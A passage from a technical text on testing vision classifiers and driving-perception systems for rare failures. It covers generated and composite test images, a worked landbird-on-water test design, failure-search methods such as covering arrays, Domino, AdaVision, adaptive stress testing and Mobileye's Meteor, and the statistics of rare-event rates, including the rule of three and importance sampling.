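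Image generators can produce a scene from a written description, so they need neither a cut-out nor a 3D model. They also add details that the description doesn't mention. In *Dataset Interfaces*, for example, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, for photographs of plates in the grass. A classifier trained on ImageNet recognised only 2% of them.

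The classifier missed the plates mainly because they were empty, and the grass had little effect. Plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, but the generator almost always drew them empty. Vendrow and colleagues then used a method that learns an artificial word for each class from its ImageNet photographs, and replaced "plate" in the prompt with that word. The new pictures looked much more like ImageNet's plates. The classifier recognised 90% of these plates in ordinary pictures, 75% in grass and 6% when the prompt asked for empty ones. The researchers also photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in grass, to confirm that emptiness was the cause.

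A generated image of a thrush on a pond could mislead in the same way if, for instance, the generator gave the bird a duck's bill. A developer should at least generate the same bird on a lawn and check that the model recognises it there.

Generators also make obvious mistakes, so researchers filter the results. Vendrow and colleagues used CLIP to discard pictures that didn't seem to show the right object and setting. This kept 80.3% of the pictures with the prompt "in the grass" but only 60.1% of those with "in the water". Some of the rejected pictures were probably bad, but CLIP can also misjudge a good picture of an object in an unusual place, so the filter may remove the images that would have made the test difficult.

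Editing a real photograph leaves the generator less to invent. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) uses one model to describe a test photograph in words, a language model to change one part of the description, such as the background, and an image generator to edit the photograph to match. The method discards changes in wording that come too close to the name of the labelled object, and pictures in which the visual change doesn't match the change in wording. The original photograph serves as the control. In one example, a network that correctly recognised a dog sled was very sensitive to the breed of the dogs. Large edits are less precise, because replacing a whole background often requires the generator to redraw part of the object too.

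Filtering for difficulty can turn generated images into a much harder test. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) generated images of 113 kinds of object combined with 468 backgrounds, and with unusual textures and materials. Before filtering, a large CLIP model recognised 95.8% of the pictures with varied backgrounds, compared with 74.6% of ImageNet photographs. The researchers then kept only images that four models all got wrong, and asked people to check them. A smaller CLIP model that was not used in the selection scored 20.6% on the pictures with unusual backgrounds in this final set.

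As with ImageNet-A, the low score shows that models share weaknesses, but 95.8% is the better guide to how a model handles pictures from this generator. In one failure, CLIP labelled a bench in a swimming pool as swimming trunks. The human check was also lenient, because people could accept an object that could merely be used as the labelled one.

Newer tests try to change less at a time. Li describes CNS-Bench (2025), which increases a generated disturbance gradually, so a developer could see at what point a classifier begins to fail. ContextShift (2026) tests detectors by changing an object's surroundings while keeping its identity. HullProbe (2026) swaps ship parts between pictures of the same class to measure which parts a classifier relies on.

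### Whole driving scenes

Testing a self-driving car in simulation requires a sequence of images that responds to the car's movements, and usually data from other sensors too. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates such sequences for its driving software. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a very large collection of videos and generates scenes a user can move through.

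The system produces both camera images and lidar data, which give distances measured with laser pulses. Waymo's examples include an elephant on the road, a tornado and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. Engineers can control a scene by changing how the car drives, by rearranging the road and the other road users, or by describing the weather, time of day or whole scene in words. The system can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. Waymo says this method gives the most realistic results because it starts from real footage.

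These claims are about what the system can generate. The announcement doesn't show whether a car that copes with a generated elephant would cope with a real one. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* points out that the company shared no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Waymo also says its software has driven billions of miles in virtual worlds, but that figure measures how much the company uses simulation, not how well simulation predicts results on the road.

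Better evidence would come from recorded drives. Engineers could generate a copy of each recorded scene, run the same perception model on the real and generated data, and compare its mistakes. They would have to compare scene by scene, because the overall failure rates could match even if the model failed on different scenes. If the model failed on 50 of 1,000 real scenes and on 50 of the 1,000 copies, and the two sets of failures were unrelated, only two or three scenes would appear in both. The simulator would then give the right failure rate but be almost useless for identifying dangerous scenes.

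This comparison is hardly possible for elephants, since Waymo has few or no real recordings of them. The closest substitute would be a large animal that the cars do encounter, such as a horse. The generated lidar data needs a separate check, because Genie 3 learned from ordinary video and Waymo had to train it further to produce lidar data. Flooded streets are especially difficult because still water can reflect laser pulses away from the sensor.

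Results with still images are a reason for caution. The generated plates made a classifier look far worse than it was, while CLIP did better on ImageNet-D's unfiltered pictures than on real photographs. One of the networks that Zaazou and Thomas trained did well on pasted images but very badly on real photographs. Artificial images can therefore make a classifier look better or worse than it is, and a developer can't correct for this without some real images for comparison.

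### A test for a landbird on water

Suppose an ecologist wants to know whether a species classifier can be trusted on images from flooded fields. The test below uses composite images because they can show the same bird on land and on water. It also includes a smaller set of real photographs to check the composites.

The ecologist collects 300 photographs of landbirds, 30 for each of ten species, and makes sure that none were in the model's training data. Another 120 photographs show scenery without birds, 30 each of ponds, flooded roads, lawns and dry roads. Each bird appears in every combination of these factors:

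| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Setting | Pond, flooded road, lawn, dry road |
| Length of the bird | 40 or 120 pixels |
| Light | Overcast or dusk |
| Part of the bird hidden | None, or the lowest quarter |

This makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 pictures of each bird and 9,600 in all.

**Matched controls.** Each picture of a bird on water has a partner that shows the same bird on land, at the same size, in the same light and in the same part of the frame. If the water hides the lowest quarter of a floating thrush, grass or fallen leaves hide the same quarter in the partner. Otherwise the test would mix the effect of water with the effect of seeing less of the bird. The ecologist also pastes each bird back onto its own surroundings, as Li did, and counts the answers that change in each direction. A net change of more than three birds in 300 would exceed Li's limit of 1%.

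The same scenes should also include some mallards and coots. Without them, a model could pass by never answering "duck".

**Realism.** Three birdwatchers who don't know the model's answers name each bird and mark any scene that could not occur. If two of them misidentify the bird or reject the scene, the ecologist removes that picture and its partner so the two sets still match. The ecologist doesn't use a model for this step because it might discard the difficult pictures. The ecologist then looks for about 100 real photographs of landbirds on water and matches each with a photograph of the same species on land, as close as possible in size, pose and light. If accuracy falls by ten points on the composites but not on the real pairs, flaws in the composites probably caused the drop.

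The correct answer is the species, whatever the setting. The ecologist records broader answers such as "thrush family" separately from wrong ones such as "mallard", and notes when a detector finds no bird, because each problem needs a different fix. For a recognition system in a car, "small bird" and the bird's position might be enough.

The ecologist fixes the pass criteria before running the model. First, the model should recognise at least 90% of the birds on land, since a lower score would mean that something other than water is causing errors. Second, the fall in accuracy from land to water should be less than five percentage points, even at the upper end of its 95% interval. The five-point limit is a judgement about how much error the survey can tolerate.

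To calculate the fall for one comparison, such as large birds in overcast light on lawns and on ponds, let b be the number of birds that the model recognises only on land and c the number that it recognises only on water. With n birds,

fall = (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The limit of five points would give these results for 300 birds:

| Only on land (b) | Only on water (c) | Fall (points) | 95% interval (points) | Result |
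|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 1.0 | −1.5 to 3.5 | Pass |
| 15 | 6 | 3.0 | 0.0 to 6.0 | Not passed; more birds needed |
| 24 | 6 | 6.0 | 2.5 to 9.5 | Not passed |

These intervals are somewhat too narrow because each pond appears behind ten different birds. To account for this, Li repeatedly resampled both the objects and the backgrounds at random and recalculated the result, and the ecologist could do the same. Anyone who first searches for the hardest combination should use half the birds and half the backgrounds for the search and the rest for the measurement.

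An average over ten species can also hide a failure in one of them. If accuracy on song thrushes fell by 30 points on water and the other nine species were unaffected, the average would fall by only three. The ecologist needs a separate limit for each species, for example that the model may correctly identify at most three fewer of its 30 birds on water than on land. Any species that exceeds the limit needs a second test with more birds, since a few extra errors among 30 could be due to chance.

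## Searching for the situations in which a model fails

The ecologist's test shows each bird in only 32 versions, so a computer can run all of them. A developer who doesn't yet suspect that water is the problem has to choose which tests to run from 40 million combinations of the six factors counted earlier (species, pose, background, light, distance and camera). Some methods spread the tests evenly over the combinations, while others use the model's mistakes to decide what to test next.

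### Covering every pair of values

Combinatorial testing comes from ordinary software. It assumes that most faults need only a few conditions at once, so a tester can cover every pair of values, or every triple, without trying every full combination. For the ecologist's four factors, eight pictures of each bird cover every pair:

| Setting | Length of the bird | Light | Part hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
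| Pond | 120 pixels | Overcast | None |
| Pond | 40 pixels | Dusk | Lowest quarter |
| Flooded road | 120 pixels | Overcast | Lowest quarter |
| Flooded road | 40 pixels | Dusk | None |
| Lawn | 120 pixels | Dusk | None |
| Lawn | 40 pixels | Overcast | Lowest quarter |
| Dry road | 120 pixels | Dusk | Lowest quarter |
| Dry road | 40 pixels | Overcast | None |

There are 36 pairs, such as "pond and dusk", and each picture covers six of them. Covering every triple takes 16 pictures. Testers call a list that covers every pair or every triple a covering array, and it reduces the number of tests much more when there are more factors. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a machine with 20 controls that have ten settings each. It has 10²⁰ combinations, but 180 tests cover every pair of settings. For the six bird factors, each of 1,000 species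 has to appear on each of 20 backgrounds, so covering every pair takes at least 20,000 pictures, or one in 2,000 of the combinations.

The eight pictures never show a small bird on a pond in overcast light, so a model that fails only on that triple would pass. In total, the list misses 24 of the 56 triples.

How much this matters depends on how many conditions must combine to cause a typical failure. In a web server that Kuhn and colleagues describe, about 40% of failures required only one particular value, about 70% required at most two, and nearly 90% required at most three. One fault in a medical device required four conditions, including a charged battery and exactly 31 elapsed days. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that nearly all the software failures studied involved one to six factors.

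These figures come from human-written programs, and a trained network may behave differently. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) tried the approach on image classifiers. It described minivans by viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 combinations. It selected 1,230 of them that together included every possible set of values for any three attributes, and used an image generator to make 16 pictures of each of the 1,230.

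In the search, one network gave the label "snowplow" to 300 of 1,000 pictures of a small orange minivan seen from behind in front of a snowy forest. Snowplows are often orange and surrounded by snow, and a rear view hides the plow. Changing any one factor alone did not cause the error, so a test that changes only the background could easily miss a failure like this. The search tried only one combination in 15, so it may have missed worse failures.

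The generated pictures were a poor guide to how often the networks failed on real photographs. ConvNeXt-B, one of the better networks, misclassified only 1% of the generated pictures as snowplows, but it made the same mistake on 6 of 16 real photographs that matched the description.

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how much a covering array misses. They asked vision-language models questions about photographs, and combined five kinds of damage to the photograph with five kinds of typing error in the question, each at four strengths. They ran all 400 combinations, so they knew every failure in the set. Two Qwen models failed under at least one combination on 26% to 29% of the questions they had answered correctly under each change alone.

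| First 25 combinations tried | Share of affected questions found, two Qwen models |
|---|---|
| Random | 43% and 44% |
| Covering array for all pairs | 53% and 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% and 68% |
| Those on which other models had failed most | 80% and 80% |

A tester who knows nothing about the model can therefore reasonably start by covering situations evenly, but earlier failures are a better guide. Collecting them takes a lot of testing, since the result in the last row relied on hundreds of thousands of answers from other models.

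Covering arrays also need a short list of values for each factor. The ecologist's list has birds of 40 and 120 pixels, so tests built from it would miss a failure that occurs only at 70. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) therefore uses a covering array for discrete factors, such as the type of car, and a separate search for continuous ones.

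### Grouping existing mistakes

A developer with a large labelled test set can start from the images the model gets wrong. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that sorts these images into groups and names each group. The method needs the images, their labels and the model's predictions.

Domino first uses CLIP, or a similar model for other kinds of data, to turn each image into a vector z. It then looks for groups whose members have similar vectors, the same label y and the same prediction ŷ. The fit between an image and group j is

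P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ

The constant γ sets how much the labels and predictions count relative to the image's appearance. Domino repeatedly assigns images to groups and adjusts the groups until the total fit stops improving. Pictures of landbirds on ponds that the model classified as waterbirds should end up together, because they look alike and the model made the same mistake on them.

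To name a group, Domino averages the group's vectors and subtracts the average for its most common class. For the landbirds, this removes most of what landbirds share and leaves something close to "water". Domino then picks the phrase whose CLIP vector best matches the remainder.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they already knew of a group of images the model did badly on. Domino found the group in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. When a shortcut caused the errors, as water does for the thrush, simply sorting the images by label and prediction worked better than Domino's grouping.

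Later tests show that Domino's results depend heavily on the data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *GH-ESD* that the ten images Domino ranked highest for each weak group in Waterbirds all belonged to that group. Only about a quarter did in NICO++, which has more kinds of object and setting.

GH-ESD starts with written descriptions of possible causes of failure, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A vision-language model scores how well each object fits the description, and the method keeps the cause if errors become more common as the score rises. About two thirds of its top ten images on NICO++ were correct. The result for cars hidden behind trees was inconclusive because the test set had too few of them.

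A group's name can also misstate why the model failed. *CB-SLICE* (2026) criticises Domino and similar methods for relying on a separate model, such as CLIP, that has no connection to how the tested model reached its answer. CLIP might name a group "pond" when the tested model failed because the birds were small.

### Searching billions of photographs with a person's help

An archive of unlabelled photographs can be far larger than a test set. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaVision, a tool that searches the five billion images of LAION-5B. The user types a topic, such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves matching photographs. The model being tested labels them, and the user marks a few of its answers as right, wrong or off-topic.

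The next search combines the vector of the typed words with those of up to three of these photographs, preferably ones the model got wrong. If the model missed a stop sign under snow, for example, the search moves towards snowy signs. When a topic stops producing failures, the language model GPT-3 suggests others, based on the topics that have produced the most. The user ends up with a list of named weaknesses and example images for each.

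In a 40-person study, users found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision as with a version that searched only for the typed words. The researchers also collected new photographs to compare AdaVision's topics with Domino's. A large classifier failed on 28.5% of the photographs for AdaVision's topics and on 7% to 9% of those for Domino's. The comparison somewhat favours AdaVision, because the researchers kept the five topics per object with the most failures. But many of Domino's descriptions, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal", were useless.

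Training the classifier on 600 of the photographs raised its accuracy on new images of the same topics from 72.6% to 91.2%, without lowering its overall accuracy on ImageNet. Training on 600 ordinary web photographs of the same objects raised accuracy on those new images to 82.5%, so more than half of the gain came from having extra pictures and the rest came from using the search to find them.

AdaVision works less well when the topic is complicated. CLIP can find stop signs in snow but may do poorly on "a thrush floating behind reeds on a flooded road". If CLIP itself treats any bird on water as a duck, it will mostly return images of ducks, and the user may conclude that the archive has no floating thrushes.

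### Looking for the likeliest failure in a simulator

With a simulator, a developer can make conditions worse until the system fails, but a sufficiently violent storm will defeat any camera. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), engineers first applied it to a system that prevents aircraft collisions. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the aim as

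maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t), subject to s_t ∈ E

where s is the state of the simulation, a is a disturbance, and E is the set of failures.

Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, applied it to software that uses lidar to detect vehicles, track them and predict their paths. They added simulated rain, which hides some lidar points and creates false ones, to 123 drives recorded in clear weather. The software failed if it lost track of a vehicle, misplaced it by more than two metres, or got its future position wrong by more than 15 metres.

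At each moment, the search picks a random pattern of rain and adds the logarithm of its probability to a running score. It subtracts a large penalty if the recording ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely failure gets the highest score. The search makes up to 2,000 tries per drive, favoring opening sequences of rain patterns that have scored well.

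In a simpler test without rain, each lidar point on one car had a 10% chance of going missing, so each additional missing point made a pattern nine times less likely (0.9/0.1). The search found that losing 15 points at one moment caused the software to detect the car as facing backwards. An attack method that does not account for probability removed 112 points, a far less likely pattern.

| Simulated rain | Drives with a failure, random search | Drives with a failure, adaptive stress testing |
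|---|---|---|
| 5–15 mm an hour | 22.1% | 31.7% |
| 20–40 mm an hour | 25.1% | 51.2% |

Both searches made the same number of tries, but the adaptive one took 90 minutes per drive and the random one took 60. With equal time, the gap would probably be smaller. The percentages also don't measure how often the software fails in rain, because each drive counts as a failure if any of up to 2,000 tries produces one.

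In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) also reported that the search tends to find accidents that no driver could have avoided, and that it keeps finding the same types. They reduced both problems by building knowledge about driving into the score. The result also depends on the simulator's probabilities. If the simulator makes heavy rain too likely, the failure that the search identifies as most likely may rarely happen in reality.

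Bayesian optimisation suits slow simulations with a few continuous factors, such as a bird's size and the brightness of the scene. The developer runs some tests and fits a statistical model that predicts the classifier's confidence in the right answer for every other setting, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. The developer then tests the setting where the confidence could be lowest, for example the one with the smallest μ − 2σ, where μ is the prediction and σ is its uncertainty. If one setting has a prediction of 0.60 ± 0.02 and another 0.70 ± 0.10, these values are 0.56 and 0.50, so the developer tests the second. The developer updates the model with the result and repeats the process until the planned number of tests is reached.

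The method returns the setting with the lowest confidence it found, which may be an unlikely one unless the developer also includes probability in the score. It becomes much less efficient with dozens of factors. It can also miss a failure confined to a narrow range of settings, because it relies on similar settings giving similar results.

### Mobileye's Meteor

In May 2026, Mobileye announced Meteor, a tool that automates much of what an AdaVision user does and adds training at the end. In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) present it as a way to avoid the slow learning of rare cases that they derive in their companion post. Meteor searches millions of hours of driving recordings. A vision-language model has already described each clip in about 120 words and scored features such as visibility and rarity.

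In their main example, the perception model misses a pedestrian, and Meteor works through these steps:

1. It proposes a cause in words, in this case that the model needs to see a head, torso and legs, and so overlooks people whose legs are hidden.
2. It turns the cause into searches, including "torso visible, no legs", "feet hidden by car hood" and "draped clothing person".
3. It retrieves matching clips and selects the most informative. If there are too few, a generator makes more.
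4. It runs the perception model on these scenes. If the loss is significantly worse than average, it accepts the proposed cause.
5. It adds the scenes to the training data.

According to Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), the generator, Genario, can repeat a scene with different weather, light and road layouts, or with obstacles of other shapes and sizes.

The high loss in the fourth step doesn't show that missing legs are the cause, because partly hidden people are harder to detect than average whatever the reason. A fairer comparison would use equally small and distant pedestrians whose legs are visible, much as the ecologist matches birds on water with birds on land. If "most informative" means the scenes that are hardest for the model, selecting them also raises the loss.

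Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write the objective as

min_θ max_s E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from G(s)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s is a scenario described in words, and G(s) supplies varied examples of that scenario. Meteor searches for the scenario with the highest average loss, and training then reduces that loss.

Their example is a motorcyclist who has fallen and lies in the road facing oncoming traffic. The invented figures below compare this with a common scenario:

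| Scenario | Share of recordings | Failure rate within the scenario | Contribution to average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | 1 in 100 | 0.01% | 1 in 1 million |
| Fallen motorcyclist | 1 in 10 million | 90% | 0.09 in 1 million |

In ordinary training, eliminating the braking errors would improve the average 11 times as much as eliminating the errors on fallen motorcyclists. Training on the scenario objective addresses the motorcyclist first, because the error rate there is 90%, compared with 0.01% for braking. The average error rate can be very low even if the car would hit almost every fallen rider it met.

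Averaging the loss within each scenario protects against bad labels. If training targeted the single example with the highest loss, that example would often be a mislabelled picture. A wrong label on one picture of a parked van has little effect on the average loss over a thousand such pictures.

Meteor's approach resembles group DRO, which also trains against the worst group, except that Meteor names the groups as it goes and finds or generates images for them. It has a similar difficulty, because a scenario that no model could handle, such as a pedestrian in fog too thick for any camera, could have the highest loss forever. Someone has to exclude such scenarios. And if Meteor describes a scenario in so much detail that only one picture fits, the protection against bad labels disappears.

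Mobileye says that Meteor deliberately ignores "black swan" events, which the company considers too unusual to recur. This saves effort, but a failure recorded only once may be the first sign of a real weakness.

Neither post gives error rates before and after training with Meteor or compares Meteor with another way of choosing data, and Mobileye does not appear to have published such results since. A useful comparison would train a second copy of the model on the same number of extra pedestrian scenes, chosen at random, and test both copies on new recordings of partly hidden people. This matters because ordinary photographs produced more than half of AdaVision's improvement.

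### When a search finds nothing

Each of these searches can find failures only in situations that its inputs or tools can represent. A covering array won't include birds on water unless someone lists water as a setting. Domino needs labelled pictures of them, and a rain simulator can't generate birds. Metzen and colleagues point out that some scenes, such as a particular arrangement of objects, are hard to describe in words, and that an image generator may be unable to produce some of the groups a tester asks for.

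Language models can suggest settings that a tester wouldn't have thought of, but the pictures still have to come from an archive or generator. Meteor could generate the query "small bird on flooded road" and retrieve nothing if the vision-language model that described the clips had labeled every such bird "debris".

A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence when the right pictures are available. Suppose an ecologist thinks there is a 50% chance that a classifier has a hidden weak group. Domino would find such a group 36% of the time, going by its published tests, and suppose it never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance of a weak group falls only to

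0.5 × 0.64 / (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5) = 39%

Wan and Wang found similar results for a fixed list of tests. Among the questions that passed every change applied alone and all 25 combinations of the strongest changes, 14% for one Qwen model and 11% for the other failed on at least one other combination.

An ecologist can check a search method by building a known failure into a classifier and seeing whether the search finds it. Metzen and colleagues built classifiers to misclassify one combination of a car's colour, type and background. With at least 16 pictures per combination, their search ranked the planted one at or near the top of 100 combinations. But they had chosen it from the same list of colours, types and backgrounds that the search used, so the check couldn't show whether the list was incomplete.

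## Estimating how often a rare failure will happen

A search may show that a model fails on landbirds on water, but an engineer deciding whether to release a vehicle also needs to know how often this will happen on the road. That depends on two numbers. Exposure is how often a situation arises per mile, hour or image. The conditional failure rate is the share of occasions on which the system fails, given that the situation has arisen. Multiplying the two for each situation and adding the results gives the overall rate:

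failures per mile = Σ (encounters per mile with situation s) × (failure rate in situation s)

Some invented figures show how this works:

| Situation | Encounters per million miles | Conditional failure rate | Failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at a crossing | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| Landbird on a flooded road | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Load fallen from a lorry | 10 | 20% | 2 |

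Pedestrians and birds contribute equally to the sum because pedestrians appear 1,000 times as often, but the model is 1,000 times less likely to fail on each one. The situations must not overlap, or the sum will count some failures twice.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 uses the same product and extends it to estimate how often failures cause harm. If a car mistakes a floating thrush for a solid obstacle and brakes hard, it causes a collision only if another vehicle is close behind and its driver can't stop in time. If one in 10 of these stops has a vehicle close behind, and one in 20 of those drivers can't stop in time, then one in 200 of these stops causes a collision.

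### The rule of three

If a model passes every trial, its failure rate may still be above zero. With a failure rate of p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons for series of more than 30 operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

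The 95% describes how the test performs over many uses. A model whose true failure rate is 3/n or more would pass at most about one time in 20, so a developer who tests 20 such models will probably see at least one pass. The 3 applies only to 95% confidence. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the worked example in ISO 21448 uses 67% confidence, which requires about 1.1/p trials, while 99% requires 4.6/p.

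One failure raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n. The developer can plan in advance to run 473 trials and allow one failure, which also shows a rate below 1%. But if the developer plans 300 trials and extends the test to 473 only after seeing one failure, a model with a true failure rate of 1% has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from about 4.9% to 7.5%. Sequential tests allow repeated checks without this problem, but they rarely shorten the test. At 99% confidence, the common version that Betschinske and colleagues examine can finish sooner than the fixed test only if the developer accepts at least a 92% chance of failing a system that is better than required.

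### Waiting for birds, or staging them

To show that a car fails on fewer than 1% of landbirds on water, an engineer needs about 300 independent encounters without a failure. If the car meets one such bird every 10,000 miles, it must drive about 3 million miles to meet 300. Engineers could instead stage 300 encounters, but the result would be reliable only to the extent that the decoys or artificial images are realistic.

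The staged trials give the conditional failure rate but not the exposure, which has to be estimated from recordings of ordinary driving. Any car with a camera can collect these, including one with a human driver. But if the engineer uses the same perception model to count the birds, the count will leave out the birds the model misses. If it misses 40% of them, the estimated exposure will be 40% too low.

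The exposure and the conditional failure rate are both uncertain, so the final bound has to allow for error in each. Suppose reviewers find 100 landbirds on water in a million miles of recordings, and the model passes all 300 staged trials. Then the exposure is at most about 122 encounters per million miles and the conditional failure rate is at most 1.23%, each with 97.5% confidence. Multiplying these gives an upper bound of 1.5 failures per million miles. Each of the two bounds has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the combined bound holds with at least 95% confidence.

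Adding many such bounds is far too pessimistic, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also points out. Suppose there are 100 equally common situations, each with 300 trials and no failures. Adding the separate bounds gives an upper bound of 1% on the average failure rate. But a model that failed 1% of the time in every situation would almost certainly have failed at least once in 30,000 trials. Treating all the trials as one test gives a bound of 3/30,000, or 0.01%.

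### Why 300 similar images are not 300 trials

The rule of three assumes that each trial gives the model a separate chance to fail. Three hundred consecutive frames of one thrush on one pond don't meet this assumption, because the bird, its pose and the light hardly change. If the model recognises the thrush in the first frame, it will probably recognise it in the rest.

Now suppose the 300 images show ten birds, with 30 frames of each, and the model always gets either all or none of a bird's frames right. The test then amounts to ten trials, so the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%, rather than the 1% an engineer would get by counting each frame as a trial.

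Artificial tests have the same problem. The ecologist's test of landbirds on water has 9,600 composite images but only 300 birds and 30 ponds. Running the same simulated scene 300 times adds no information if the software gives the same answer every time. If its answers vary, repeating the scene shows how often the software fails in that scene, but not how often it would fail with other birds or in other light.

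Independent trials can also be unrepresentative. Testing on three hundred different birds at midday gives a bound on the failure rate at midday, but that bound may not hold at dusk. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that software updates and changing surroundings can break the usual assumption that the failure rate stays constant. If an update changes how the model handles small objects, the engineer can't simply combine the trials from before and after it.

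### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to whole cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless fleet would need 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. They also calculated the mileage for harder questions and more common events:

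| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below that of human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

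For the second row, estimating a rate to within 20% takes (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 events. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. The last row assumes an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Fleets are now much larger. Waymo's recall over school buses covered about 3,000 vehicles, and that many cars driving nonstop at the same speed would cover the distance in about five months. They would still need about 17 years to cover 11 billion miles, and their software would change many times in that period. Test driving is therefore practical for measuring rates of crashes and injuries, but slow for detecting a modest difference in deaths.

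### Importance sampling

Staging rare situations saves miles but makes failures look far too common. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each test a weight. Let p(x) be the probability of scene x in real use and q(x) its probability in the test. If fᵢ is 1 when the system fails in test i and 0 when it succeeds, the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) Σ fᵢ wᵢ, where wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

A scene that is 500 times as common in the test as in use counts for 1/500 as much. The q's cancel, because q(x) × p(x)/q(x) = p(x), so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the real failure rate on average.

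Suppose one bird in 1,000 that a car meets is on water. The model fails on 20% of these birds and on 0.01% of all others, so its real failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. A test of 1,000 ordinary encounters has a 74% chance of showing no failures at all. The engineer instead tests 500 birds on water and 500 elsewhere:

| Scene | Share in use | Share in test | Weight | Failures expected in the test |
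|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird on water | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 100 |
| Bird elsewhere | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 0.05 |

The test typically finds 100 failures on water and none elsewhere. The raw failure rate is 10%, but the weighted estimate is 100 × 0.002/1,000, or 2 in 10,000. This is reasonably close to the real rate but a little low, because it misses the rare failures elsewhere.

The same example shows how large weights can ruin the estimate. In about one test in 20, the model also fails on a bird that isn't on water. That failure adds 1.998/1,000 and raises the estimate from 2 to 22 in 10,000. The method is still unbiased, but only because estimates that are slightly too low most of the time are balanced by occasional ones that are seven times too high. Testing more birds away from water would fix the problem here, but in a complicated simulation the engineer may not know which scenes have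 large weights until one of them fails.

A wrong exposure estimate is harder to notice. If one bird in 100 is on water during a wet winter, the real failure rate rises to about 21 in 10,000, but an engineer who uses the old share will still estimate 2 in 10,000. More tests wouldn't correct this error, because they would only narrow the interval around the wrong estimate.

The test must also give every possible failure some chance of appearing. If it includes no dusk scenes, failures at dusk add nothing to the estimate or to its apparent uncertainty. Including too few leads to the problem of large weights. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which studies rare outputs of language models, calls this "under-coverage" and warns that the estimate can collapse even when the test produces many failures.

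Some newer methods adjust the test distribution as results come in. The algorithm in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines several distributions so that it can cover separate kinds of failure. In numerical examples, it accurately estimated probabilities between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator whose error bounds hold for a limited number of samples. Both approaches still need the right exposure, p(x).

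Importance sampling is also hard to apply to test driving on real roads. An engineer could choose routes with many ponds and weight the results, but would need to know how those routes differ from ordinary driving in traffic, weather, road layout and everything else. Betschinske and colleagues found no published work that had done this.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare failure through a series of more common near-failures. It needs a score that shows how close each simulated run came to failing. For a car approaching an object on a flooded road, the score could be the smallest gap between them. The chance of a collision is then a product:

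P(collision) = P(gap under 5 m) × P(under 2 m, given under 5 m) × P(under 0.5 m, given under 2 m) × P(contact, given under 0.5 m)

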